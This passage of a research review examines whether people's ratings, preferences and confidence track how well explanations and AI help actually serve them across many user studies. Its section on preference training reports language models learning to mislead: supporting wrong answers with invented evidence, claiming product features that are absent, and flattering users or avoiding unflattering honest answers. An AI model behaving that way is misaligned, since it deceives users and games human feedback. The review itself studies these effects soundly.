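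Satisfaction and performance conflict less than they first appear to. Average satisfaction was 3.98 out of 5 for Grad-CAM, 3.91 for Guided Backpropagation and 3.87 for LIME, the same order as the accuracy estimates. These gaps are too small to rely on, but for most practical purposes so are the differences of two or three percentage points in accuracy. The study shows that the questionnaire did not detect a small advantage that the test did. Kares and colleagues note that the photograph was clearly visible behind the Grad-CAM maps, faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind the Guided Backpropagation maps. Grad-CAM's advantage may therefore come from the presentation rather than the method.

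Before the main task, after reading the instructions and working through two examples, 96% of the same participants agreed that they had a good understanding of how to use the maps to evaluate a classifier. They then misjudged 37% to 40% of the photographs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They may well have understood the maps without learning much about the classifier.

Sometimes the reverse happens, and ratings differ much more than performance. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. One group received counterfactual explanations, such as that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of four. Another received causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank four units. A control group was told only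 the outcome. Satisfaction averaged 27.8 out of 40 for counterfactual explanations and 22.8 for causal ones. Accuracy was 63.6% and 61.4% respectively, a difference that could easily be chance. The control group was the least accurate, at 59.0%, but it was more satisfied than the causal group, with an average of 25.9. Warren and colleagues suggest that a one-line cause may annoy people because it adds so little to what they can already see.

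Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared four kinds of explanation of agents that play the video game Ms. Pacman. They had trained each agent for one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. Each of the 100 participants saw all four kinds of explanation and chose which of the four goals they thought the agent was pursuing, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how easy it was to identify the goal and how well the explanation helped them understand it.

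| Explanation | Goal identified correctly | Ease (1–5) | Understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the agent's future rewards | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Heat map for the next action | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

The video had the highest ratings and the highest accuracy, but the ratings ranked the other explanations badly. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video for understanding, though it left them close to guessing. It was presumably easy to read, and it told people the agent's next move, though not its goal. The forecast of rewards was the most technical of the four and came last on both ratings, despite being second in accuracy. The low ratings are partly defensible, because that accuracy came almost entirely from one goal, losing a life.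 It was the only goal with negative rewards, so a minus sign gave it away, and people did little better than chance on the other three. Towers and colleagues asked only four questions per explanation, too few to say much about any one person.

### Where ratings and tests have agreed

The studies with some agreement between ratings and tests might show what makes a rating informative. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025) used a system that recommends a restaurant to five friends based on their ratings. The system followed one of three rules: choose the restaurant with the highest total, the one with the most ratings above 3, or the one whose lowest rating was highest ("least misery"). The 271 participants got no explanation, a written one, or a written one with a chart. They then answered six questions in which they had to predict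 a recommendation, say what would change it, or spot a wrong one. They also rated how well they understood the system and could predict it.

Explanations had no reliable effect on test scores or on people's ratings. The system's rule affected both, and both were lowest when the rule counted the ratings above 3. The questionnaire alone would have shown a designer which rule to avoid. But people gave the highest ratings under the highest-total rule and scored best on the test under the least-misery rule. They also rated their understanding lower after attempting the six questions than before. Trying to use what they knew seems to have made some of them notice gaps, which suggests that their earlier ratings partly reflected optimism they had not yet tested.

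Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found a link at the level of individuals, but only after adjusting for other factors. They developed a six-item scale of how predictable a system feels, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." Two hundred people watched a system classify sentences as positive or negative, predicted its decisions for new sentences, and filled in this scale and one for trust. The predictability rating alone had practically no correlation with correct predictions (.05). But in a statistical model that also included trust and several other factors, people with higher predictability ratings did moderately better, and people with more trust did worse.

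These results are compatible because the two ratings are correlated (.56). Among people with equal trust in the system, those who felt better able to predict it were somewhat better at doing so. But people who found the system predictable also tended to trust it more, and higher trust was associated with more mistakes, so the two tendencies cancel out in a simple comparison. Schuff and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which trust ratings did not predict performance. The result from Schuff and colleagues suggests that people's ratings of a specific ability can partly reflect that ability. However, a researcher who collected only that rating would not find the relationship, and the result comes from one sample and a fairly complicated model.

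In the same experiment, heat maps led to higher predictability ratings than bar charts with the same information, without a detectable change in correct predictions. When Schuff and colleagues made the system more random, correct predictions fell, but the ratings didn't. They suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people mistook their own sense of whether a sentence sounds positive for knowledge of the system. In an invented task with shapes, where people had no such sense to rely on, the scale did distinguish the groups it should. But unfamiliar material isn't enough to make ratings reliable. Nobody had prior ideas about Baer and colleagues' curves either, and more than a third of the people with the worst maps still said they understood.

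People can also rate a single prediction instead of the whole system. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), people used explanations to predict how a model would classify pictures of birds, and rated their confidence in each answer on a four-point scale. With one explanation method, confidence averaged 2.95 for correct answers and 2.32 for incorrect ones. Towers and colleagues also collected confidence ratings for each answer. With the videos, people were right in 31% of the answers they marked "unconfident" and 60% of those they marked "very confident". With the sentences about the next action, they were right in 29% and 21%. As with the heat maps over curves, people's ratings followed their accuracy when they could learn from the explanation, but not when they had to guess.

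## Do people do better with the help they prefer?

A retailer may not mind whether its fraud analysts understand the model, as long as they make better decisions. A manager choosing between two explanation displays could let the analysts try both and keep the one they like better. That works if the analysts prefer the display that improves their decisions, but they may like a display for other reasons.

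### Examples or ingredients

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with photographs of food. People decided for each of 24 meals whether fat made up more than a given share of its nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer. It was right about 18 meals and wrong about six, and the errors came at the same points in the sequence for everyone.

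The AI gave one of two kinds of explanation. An example-based explanation showed four other meals that the AI treated as similar and stated whether they were above or below the threshold. An ingredient-based explanation listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. Either kind could reveal an error. In one case the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, which people could notice by comparing the photographs. In another it listed avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

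The analysis covered 102 people. Eighteen had no AI, 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 65 saw recommendations with explanations, one kind for half of the meals and the other kind for the rest. Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with explanations added. People who saw explanations also rated the AI higher for trust and helpfulness, but they performed better with the kind of explanation they rated lower.

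| | Ingredients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall | 63% | 37% |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.68 | 3.44 |
| Helpfulness of the AI (1–5) | 3.92 | 3.65 |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Each question had only two possible answers, so being right when the AI was wrong meant rejecting its advice. With ingredient lists, people followed good advice 81% of the time and bad advice 52% of the time. With examples, the figures were 78% and 37%. People were therefore better at telling good advice from bad with examples, which most of them liked less.

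Overall accuracy was almost the same with either explanation, because the AI was usually right. Weighting the figures by how often it was right gives 0.75 × 0.81 + 0.25 × 0.48 = 0.73 for ingredients and 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74 for examples. How much accuracy people lose by choosing the popular explanation depends on how often the AI errs. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, examples would lead by six points. If the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, ingredient lists would lead, but only if their three-point advantage on correct advice is real, which the experiment can't establish.

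The differences in opinion were also small. The gap in trust was a quarter of a point, and the 63% was 41 of 65 people, just enough to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Each person saw only three AI errors with each kind of explanation, so a gap of 15 percentage points is about half a meal per person. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the experiment with an almost identical set-up and got the same main results, so these are less likely to be due to chance. But they compared the two kinds of explanation and don't report whether the people who preferred the ingredient lists were the ones who missed more errors.

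### The same explanations in a different task

In a separate experiment, 183 people saw the same 24 meals with the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide, a task called forward simulation. This task reversed the preferences. When asked which AI they would rather have for judging the fat content of food, 62% chose the one with examples, whereas the participants who had actually judged fat content preferred ingredient lists. Trust was also higher with examples, at 3.55 against 3.40.

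Accuracy on the prediction test was 64% with both kinds of explanation, so the test did not reveal the difference in how well they helped people catch errors. It was probably a weak test, because someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have scored 75%, if each of the AI's errors led it to a wrong decision. A researcher who chose explanations based on people's preferences in the prediction task would still have picked the ones that helped people catch errors in the real task.

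Buçinca and colleagues explain the reversal by people's tendency to avoid mental effort when they can. The prediction task required people to work through the explanations, so they liked the kind that took less work. They rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding (2.94 against 2.79 out of 5). In the real task, people could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation. The researchers suspect people did this more often with ingredient lists, because checking a list requires thinking about how fatty each ingredient is. A demanding explanation may also have made the AI seem more competent.

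This account fits both results, but the measures listed for the real task do not include mental effort or time spent on the explanations, so nobody checked whether people skipped the lists. It may instead be easier to see that a photograph doesn't match than to notice a wrong word in a list, however hard people try.

A third study gives the account some support. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, ten found them easier to understand and nine said they trusted them more. These responses resemble those from the prediction task, even though the participants did the real one. The researchers think that talking made people pay attention to the explanations. But the group was tiny, and its members seemed to accept wrong advice more often with examples, the opposite of what happened in the main experiment. The manager's analysts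 may therefore prefer a different display when talking through it in an interview than when working through a queue of payments.

### Choosing a plan, then using one

A larger experiment tested the same idea on a different kind of help. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), 126 people answered 300 maths and trivia questions using step-by-step plans written by language models. The study directly tests whether people can recognise help that works. It can't show whether they understand an AI, because the plans describe how to find an answer and don't explain why an AI system gave an output.

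Participants read two plans for each question and chose the one that seemed likely to give a faster or more accurate answer. The software then assigned one of the two at random, regardless of the choice, and showed it one step at a time. Participants had three minutes to answer, with a calculator for maths questions and a web search for trivia. The researchers collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 uses of a plan.

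Measuring which plan helped more is harder than it sounds. Nobody can try both plans on the same question, because by the second attempt they know the answer. Each plan therefore had its own set of users, about seven on average, and a plan could look good only because strong users happened to get it. Balepur and colleagues dealt with this by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each person *j* a skill θⱼ and each combination of question and plan *i* a difficulty βᵢ, and estimates both from everyone's answers. The chance of a correct answer is

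P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γᵢ(θⱼ − βᵢ)))

The chance of a correct answer is 50% when skill equals difficulty, and γᵢ sets how sharply that chance changes as the two move apart. Suppose γ is 1 for two plans for the same question. People with a skill of 1 use Plan A and get 73% right, while people with a skill of −1 use Plan B and get 50% right. The formula then gives Plan A a difficulty of 0 and Plan B a difficulty of −1. Plan B is more helpful despite its users' lower score, because someone with a skill of 0 would have a 73% chance with Plan B and a 50% chance with Plan A.

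The full model also uses response time, with higher difficulty predicting slower answers and higher skill predicting faster ones. It uses times only from correct answers, since a slow failure could mean either confusion or persistence. Both plans are for the same question, so a difference in difficulty comes from the plans rather than the question. Plain averages of accuracy and time led to the same conclusions.

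They then checked how often various signals identified the more helpful plan, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. One signal came from reward models, which are trained to score answers the way people would.

| What picked the plan | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of users | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, asked which plan would help users more | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Success of a GPT-4o agent that followed the plans | 57.3% | 62.7% |
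| Six reward models | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% |

None of them did well. With 150 questions in each column, the margin of error is about eight points either way, so the users' choices can't be distinguished from guessing. There is also no good evidence that GPT-4o judged better than the users.

These figures probably make the signals look somewhat worse than they are, because there were only seven users per plan. If one plan really works for 80% of people and the other for 60%, the better plan will come out ahead in only about 79% of comparisons this small (counting a tie as half). Even a perfect judge would seem to be wrong about a fifth of the time. Answer times add some information, so a perfect judge might score higher than this, but is unlikely to reach 100%.

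A second test largely avoids this problem. The software assigned plans at random, so some people used the plan they had chosen and others used the one they had rejected. The researchers could compare the two cases over thousands of uses without deciding which plan was better for any one question. Accuracy and speed rarely differed between them. If people had different needs and each knew their own, they should have done better with the plan they chose, even if the majority vote was useless.

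The participants chose before using a plan, whereas in the food experiment they chose after using both kinds of explanation. The results with plans therefore show that people are bad at predicting what will help them, and the food experiment suggests that trying the help first doesn't necessarily correct this.

### What people liked about the plans

Users preferred plans with fewer steps. In trivia, they also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, and in maths, plans with less varied wording, perhaps because these look orderly. Such features explained 12% to 14% of the variation in users' preferences and almost none of the variation in helpfulness. Plans with fewer steps did help people with trivia, so preferring them was not always a mistake. Asking people to explain their choices might not have revealed these patterns. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing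 Assistance* (2026) reports that people misreport what drives their preferences for help with emails.

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users had preferred the less helpful plan. One question was about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. The plans were similar, but one had users look for Stanton's "major films" and the other for the "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, and several of them typed that phrase into the search tool, which led them to the page for *John Carter*. Accuracy was 67% with the preferred plan and 100% with the other.

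A maths question described a basketball player who scored 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-pointers in each, and asked for the average number of three-pointers per game. The popular plan worked with totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other plan first divided 345 by 15 to get 23 points a game, then subtracted 4 points for free throws and 10 for two-pointers, leaving 9 points, or three three-pointers. Both plans are valid, but only 30% of those who used the popular one got the answer right at the first attempt, while everyone who used the other did.

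In both examples, the problem appeared only when someone carried out the steps. In 100 failed attempts with the least helpful plans, the most common problem was also that the person or the AI agent carried out a correct step badly. Checking the plan for mistakes would not reveal this. Explanations may have a similar weakness, since an analyst can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct list of risk factors.

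### Preferring something for a good reason

People may also want things from an AI besides better results. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played trading games in groups of three, with a different kind of AI help in each game. An Advisor proposed each move for the player to accept or change, a Coach commented on the player's own move, and a Delegate moved for the player without asking. All three used the same language model. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44% of players picked the Advisor, 19% the Delegate and 15% the Coach, and the rest wanted no help.

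Only access to the Delegate seemed to raise the groups' gains. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI achieved 54% of the best possible total, and the Delegate was associated with another 8.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the Advisor. Players often changed or ignored the Advisor's proposals, even though these tended to create more value than the players' own.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The *p*-value for the Delegate's effect was .033, but rose to .10 after a correction for testing three kinds of help. The estimated gain for an individual player was 2.8 points and could have been chance. Someone who chose the Advisor may therefore have given up very little, and one such player said it left them with "full control". Preferring control isn't necessarily a mistake, even though the preference is a poor guide to performance.

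*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also found a gap between what people preferred and how well they did, this time using behaviour instead of a questionnaire to measure preference. In the study, 243 people wrote code with help from one of seven language models or with none. Models with higher scores on standard coding tests made people more productive, mainly by saving time. Software recorded how often people accepted a model's suggestions or copied its code, but these rates were related to how helpful people found the model and not reliably to how well they did.

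People can sometimes judge how well they are doing. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game and rated their own success. Their ratings correlated with their score, the number of discs they held at the end, about equally with AI help (.41) and without it (.43). Players could presumably see the result, whereas a fraud analyst may not learn for weeks whether a payment was honest. But the visible score was a bad guide to learning, since people who did better with the AI's help tended to do worse when they later played alone (a correlation of −.31).

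### When preferences train the model

In a study of explanations, a misleading preference leads to the wrong choice of display. Developers of language models also use preferences to change what the model produces, and then the same error can grow. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* that reproduces their choices, commonly through the formula

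P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. The formula has the same form as the one for plans, but it uses which answer people chose instead of whether they succeeded. The language model is therefore rewarded for help that looks useful if that is what people choose.

The reward models that Balepur and colleagues tested fit this description. They matched users' preferences in 53% to 67% of the pairs but picked the more helpful plan in only 51% to 60%. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports, in a review of other research, that models trained to imitate human preferences favour longer answers, while people overrate the accuracy of assertive answers and like answers that agree with them. Users preferred shorter plans, however, perhaps because they had to carry them out. Developers therefore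 can't fix the problem in every setting by penalising length.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a small language model answered questions about long passages and gave an argument for each answer. People had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The researchers trained the model with one of two reward models, both based on human judgements. After training, people accepted its answers more often, by 6 or 9 percentage points depending on the reward model, but the answers were barely more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. The model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, which made its arguments more plausible but no more reliable.

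With a longer time limit, people would probably have caught more of the errors in the passage. But people are often in a hurry when they rate an AI's answers, and fraud analysts usually are too.

### Asking again after the outcome

If people misjudge help because they don't yet know how it will turn out, asking them later might be enough. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a shopping chatbot. One learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given once the shopper knew whether the product met their needs. A larger language model played the shopper and gave all the ratings in training. The researchers then tested the chatbots on 200 real people, who each had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products.

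| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A decision scored −1 if the product failed the requirement, 0 if the person bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. The first chatbot sometimes claimed that a product had a feature it lacked, and its customers would, on average, have scored higher by buying nothing. Yet its immediate ratings were as good as the second chatbot's.

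People who were more satisfied straight after talking to the second chatbot had also tended to make better decisions, but there was no detectable link for the first. As with Baer and colleagues' heat maps, people's opinions were informative when what they had read was true. Researchers who rely on ratings, however, usually want to use them to find out whether an explanation is true.

The main weakness is that the feedback was simulated, so the findings about training on immediate satisfaction depend on real shoppers rating the way the simulated one did. Both chatbots were also small models by current standards.

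Evidence from AI products in use is more mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had marked with a thumbs up or down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, or in which they handed over personal judgements and decisions to the AI. But ratings were much lower when users had already acted on the AI's judgement or sent a message it wrote, and often voiced regret. Ratings stayed above average when users had apparently come to believe something false, presumably because they hadn't noticed.

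That looks like a bad signal to train on, but developers don't have to use it directly. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They kept the answer this model scored highest out of as many as 32 to the same prompt, which barely changed the share of problematic answers. So the model's scores did not favour such answers the way users apparently did, but they did not filter them out either.

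Some developers have come to distrust raw approval ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes work to improve chatbots already in public use, reports that users rarely gave a thumbs up to a clarifying question, even a useful one, and often gave one at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was flattering them. A model trained to predict these ratings therefore favoured long answers and flattery. The developers stopped optimising directly for the ratings and kept them as one of several scores for ranking answers.

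*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that newer models no longer praise users effusively, but avoid giving an answer when an honest one would be unflattering. Many people still like being agreed with. When 500 participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tried an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 55% chose to continue with the agreeable one. They mostly said that it understood them and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so at least some of them seem to have knowingly chosen it for other reasons.

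A different proposal is to learn each person's preferences separately. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that one reward model, trained on the choices of a limited group, can't serve billions of people who want different things. Personalization makes sense for tone or level of detail, but it would not have helped with the plans, because people did no better with the ones they had personally chosen.

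Researchers can collect later ratings from real users, but the process is slow. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation afterwards, and again when they seem to have acted on it, for example when a booking confirmation arrives. In two weeks, eight participants had 182 such conversations and gave second ratings for 71 of them. When their trust ratings changed, they mostly fell, and participants attributed the changes to checking other sources and reconsidering their options. Eight people are too few to show how common this is, and the extension cannot confirm whether someone followed the advice.

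## What does a person's confidence in a decision reveal?

Researchers can check a person's confidence in a decision against its outcome, but they can't mark a preference for one display over another as right or wrong. If a fraud analyst is 90% sure of each of 50 decisions, about 45 should be correct. Without the outcomes, a rise in confidence is hard to interpret, because people become more confident when they understand more, but also when an explanation merely sounds good or leaves out reasons for doubt.

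### Confidence in what?

"How confident are you?" can refer to a person's confidence in their own decision or in the AI. An analyst who overrules a risk score may be very sure of the decision because they have little confidence in the score. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured both. People who were more confident in themselves before a task did it more accurately, but their confidence in the AI had no such link with accuracy. A single question about "confidence" could have mixed the two ratings and obscured this difference.

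Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people only about the AI. In their main experiments, 301 people read a language model's answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. With the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers deliberately included many that the model was unsure about, so it got only 50% to 63% right, and people who expected its normal accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why longer explanations raised people's estimates even when the answers were no better. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the finding about length is as much about the readers as the models.

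### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives the usual standard: of all the judgements a person makes with 70% confidence, about 70% should be correct. A simple summary is

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

A negative result means underconfidence. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) warn that researchers often confuse this measure with discrimination, which is how well people's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. The simplest measure of discrimination is average confidence on right answers minus average confidence on wrong ones.

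Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments without explanations, gets 70 right and is 70% confident on average, so overconfidence is zero. With explanations, the analyst still gets 70 right but is now 85% confident on average, which is 15 points of overconfidence. How much harm this does depends on which payments the analyst became more confident about. The table shows two possibilities.

| | Confidence on the 70 right | Confidence on the 30 wrong | Average | Overconfidence | Discrimination |
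|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76% | 56% | 70% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Explanation raises both equally | 91% | 71% | 85% | 15 points | 20 points |
| Explanation mostly raises confidence in errors | 85% | 85% | 85% | 15 points | 0 points |

For simplicity, suppose confidence doesn't vary among the right decisions or among the wrong ones. If the analyst sends every payment decided with less than 60% confidence to a senior colleague, the colleague will review all 30 errors when there are no explanations, but none when there are. The retailer can fix this in the middle row by raising the cut-off to 80%, but in the bottom row no cut-off will separate the errors from the right decisions.

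Many studies measure confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. A rating of 4 out of 5 doesn't mean 80% sure, so accuracy can't be subtracted from it. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) addressed this by converting five levels of confidence to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. People who checked claims with help from retrieved passages or AI explanations had an average confidence above 0.6 even on the judgements they got wrong. That suggests overconfidence, but the exact amount depends on the conversion.

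Researchers can measure discrimination on any rating scale, not only percentages, by comparing ratings on right and wrong answers. Fleming and Lau advise against using a plain correlation, because it also changes with a person's general habit of ticking high or low. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* likewise holds that a measure should not depend on this habit, because people are free to use whichever end of the scale they like. A better measure is the area under a curve that plots the share of right answers rated high against the share of wrong answers rated high. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination.

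Even this measure depends on how well people do the task. Someone who guesses between two options will be right half the time, but can't tell which guesses are right.

When people have some basis for a decision, their confidence usually gives some indication of whether they are right. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a correlation of .48 between a person's confidence ratings and their accuracy at each rating. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) also reports that accuracy rose with confidence, more steeply for one set of cases than for another. It found no evidence that the type of explanation made much difference to this relationship.

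### Looking for whatever makes doctors confident

Some researchers have tried to maximise confidence. In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) trained a neural network to predict whether patients with heart failure would die within a year. They wanted to find out which evidence about the network would most increase doctors' confidence in it. The evidence included the training data, the network's accuracy, simplified versions of the network, and a tool for changing a patient's details and seeing how the risk score changed. Three doctors had already helped remove evidence that seemed unlikely to increase trust.

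A learning algorithm then chose which sequence of evidence to show. After each sequence, the doctor rated their confidence in the network from 1 to 5, and the algorithm used the rating as its reward. The method, called UCB1, picks the sequence *k* with the highest value of

*r̄*ₖ + √(2 ln *n* / *n*ₖ)

where *r̄*ₖ is the average reward for that sequence so far, *n*ₖ is how often the algorithm has shown it, and *n* is the total number of showings. The algorithm therefore returns to a sequence either because doctors gave it high ratings or because few doctors have seen it.

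Fourteen doctors took part, and 30 machine learning experts predicted how an average doctor would respond. The experts expected the sequence with everything except the training method to do best, but the doctors rated four other sequences higher. The longest sequence led to lower confidence than shorter ones. The interactive tool seemed to raise doctors' confidence a lot, while learning whether the patient had survived added only a little. With so few doctors, these differences are only hints, and Lahav and colleagues say they needed more participants to reach statistical significance.

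The network was equally accurate whichever sequence a doctor saw. A sequence that raised a doctor's confidence could have brought it closer to what the network's accuracy justified or made it too high, and the algorithm would have received the same reward either way. Patient outcomes are direct evidence of whether the predictions were right, so it is worrying that an algorithm that maximises confidence is unlikely to show them if they barely change the confidence rating.

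Lahav and colleagues reasoned, sensibly, that an accurate model does no good if doctors refuse to use it. Their network was also slightly better than clinicians' existing risk score. If you picked one patient who died and one who survived, the network gave the higher risk to the one who died 72.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the existing score. More confidence would have helped doctors who were unfairly dismissing the network, but the study could not identify them.

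### Surer analysts, similar decisions

When Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the fraud experiment with an option to escalate, they also recorded the analysts' confidence. Only three professional analysts were available, so the researchers randomly assigned payments, rather than people, to seven conditions, with 500 payments in each. The analysts first saw the order details alone, then the model's score as well, and then an explanation too. After each decision, they rated their confidence and the quality of the information from 1 to 5.

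| What the analysts saw | "Sure" of decision (5 out of 5) | Information rated 4 or 5 | Payments escalated | Dollar regret | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 12% | 43% | 5.9% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 24% | 54% | 2.2% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| With SHAP | 27% | 64% | 3.2% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| With LIME | 36% | 68% | 2.6% | 11.6% | 58 s |

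The times include ten minutes for each escalated payment, and lower regret means less lost revenue.

When the analysts got the model's score, they were sure twice as often, escalated fewer than half as many payments and made more correct decisions. Adding explanations raised their confidence further, clearly for LIME and TreeInterpreter, and made them slower, but the researchers found no significant change in escalations or losses. The analysts were most confident with LIME, which also had the highest losses, though the difference in losses could easily be due to chance.

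Amarasinghe and colleagues treat the escalation rate as an objective measure of confidence, but it is a weak one here. With the score alone, the analysts escalated only about 11 payments out of 500, so the rate could hardly fall. Analysts also escalate the payments they doubt most, while "sure" counts the decisions with the highest confidence rating, so explanations could have made them surer about payments they would never have escalated anyway. Losses didn't improve, which is better evidence that the extra confidence was of little use.

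Practice might also explain the rising confidence, since the explanations always came after the other stages. But the last two conditions, which used fake explanations, make this less likely. The fake explanations listed either random factors or irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address. Confidence fell to about what it had been with the score alone, and the analysts rated the information worse than the order details alone, although they still had those details and the score. They could evidently tell a reasonable explanation from a silly one, but their decisions were about as good with either.

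### Three attempts at each puzzle

In the fraud study, each analyst saw a given payment in only one condition. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead followed people through each decision. Twenty-seven participants worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel, and earned more for correct answers. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanation was either a heat map or a written reason from a language model. Participants knew that the AI had previously been right about 76% of the time.

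| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised accuracy by about 13 points and left confidence almost unchanged, while the explanation raised confidence and left accuracy almost unchanged. Anyone who looked only at confidence would have concluded that the explanation helped and the AI's answer didn't.

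The rise of 0.2 points is small, and the explanation may not have caused all of it. Everyone saw the explanation at the third attempt, so some of the extra confidence could have come from looking at the same puzzle a third time. A comparison group that made a third attempt without an explanation would have shown how much of the rise came from repetition.

People's confidence before they saw the AI's answer did affect whether they switched to it. When the AI disagreed with them, each extra point of confidence cut the odds of switching by about 42%. If someone with a rating of 3 had a 50% chance of switching, someone with a 4 would have about a 37% chance. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), the more confident of the 16 participants likewise accepted fewer of the AI's suggestions when it gave no explanations. High confidence in one's own decision can therefore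 mean that someone has ignored the AI, which is another reason to distinguish it from a stated willingness to act on advice.

Cohen and colleagues also ran a study in which some confidence in the explanations was justified. Eighty people answered logic questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers got 48.5% right, and those who also saw its written explanations got 72.5%. This second group rated the explanations highly for clarity and trust, and in this case the high ratings accompanied better results. A plausible reason is that people can check a written argument about a logic question line by line, whereas a description of a visual pattern is harder to verify.

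### When explanations leave confidence unchanged

Explanations don't always make people more confident. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on whether eight claims were true or false. For each claim, participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read the AI's reasons for its verdict, another read why it was certain or uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty percentage. Their confidence averaged 5.70, 5.78 and 5.78 out of 7, respectively. Sun (2026) includes the same experiment in a doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, so the two reports count as one result.

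All three groups could open the documents behind the AI's verdict. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with explanations. People with explanations were thus just as confident after checking less. This didn't seem to hurt them, as they were no more likely to use the AI's wrong verdicts. But the study didn't test how explanations affect confidence when people have nothing else to read.

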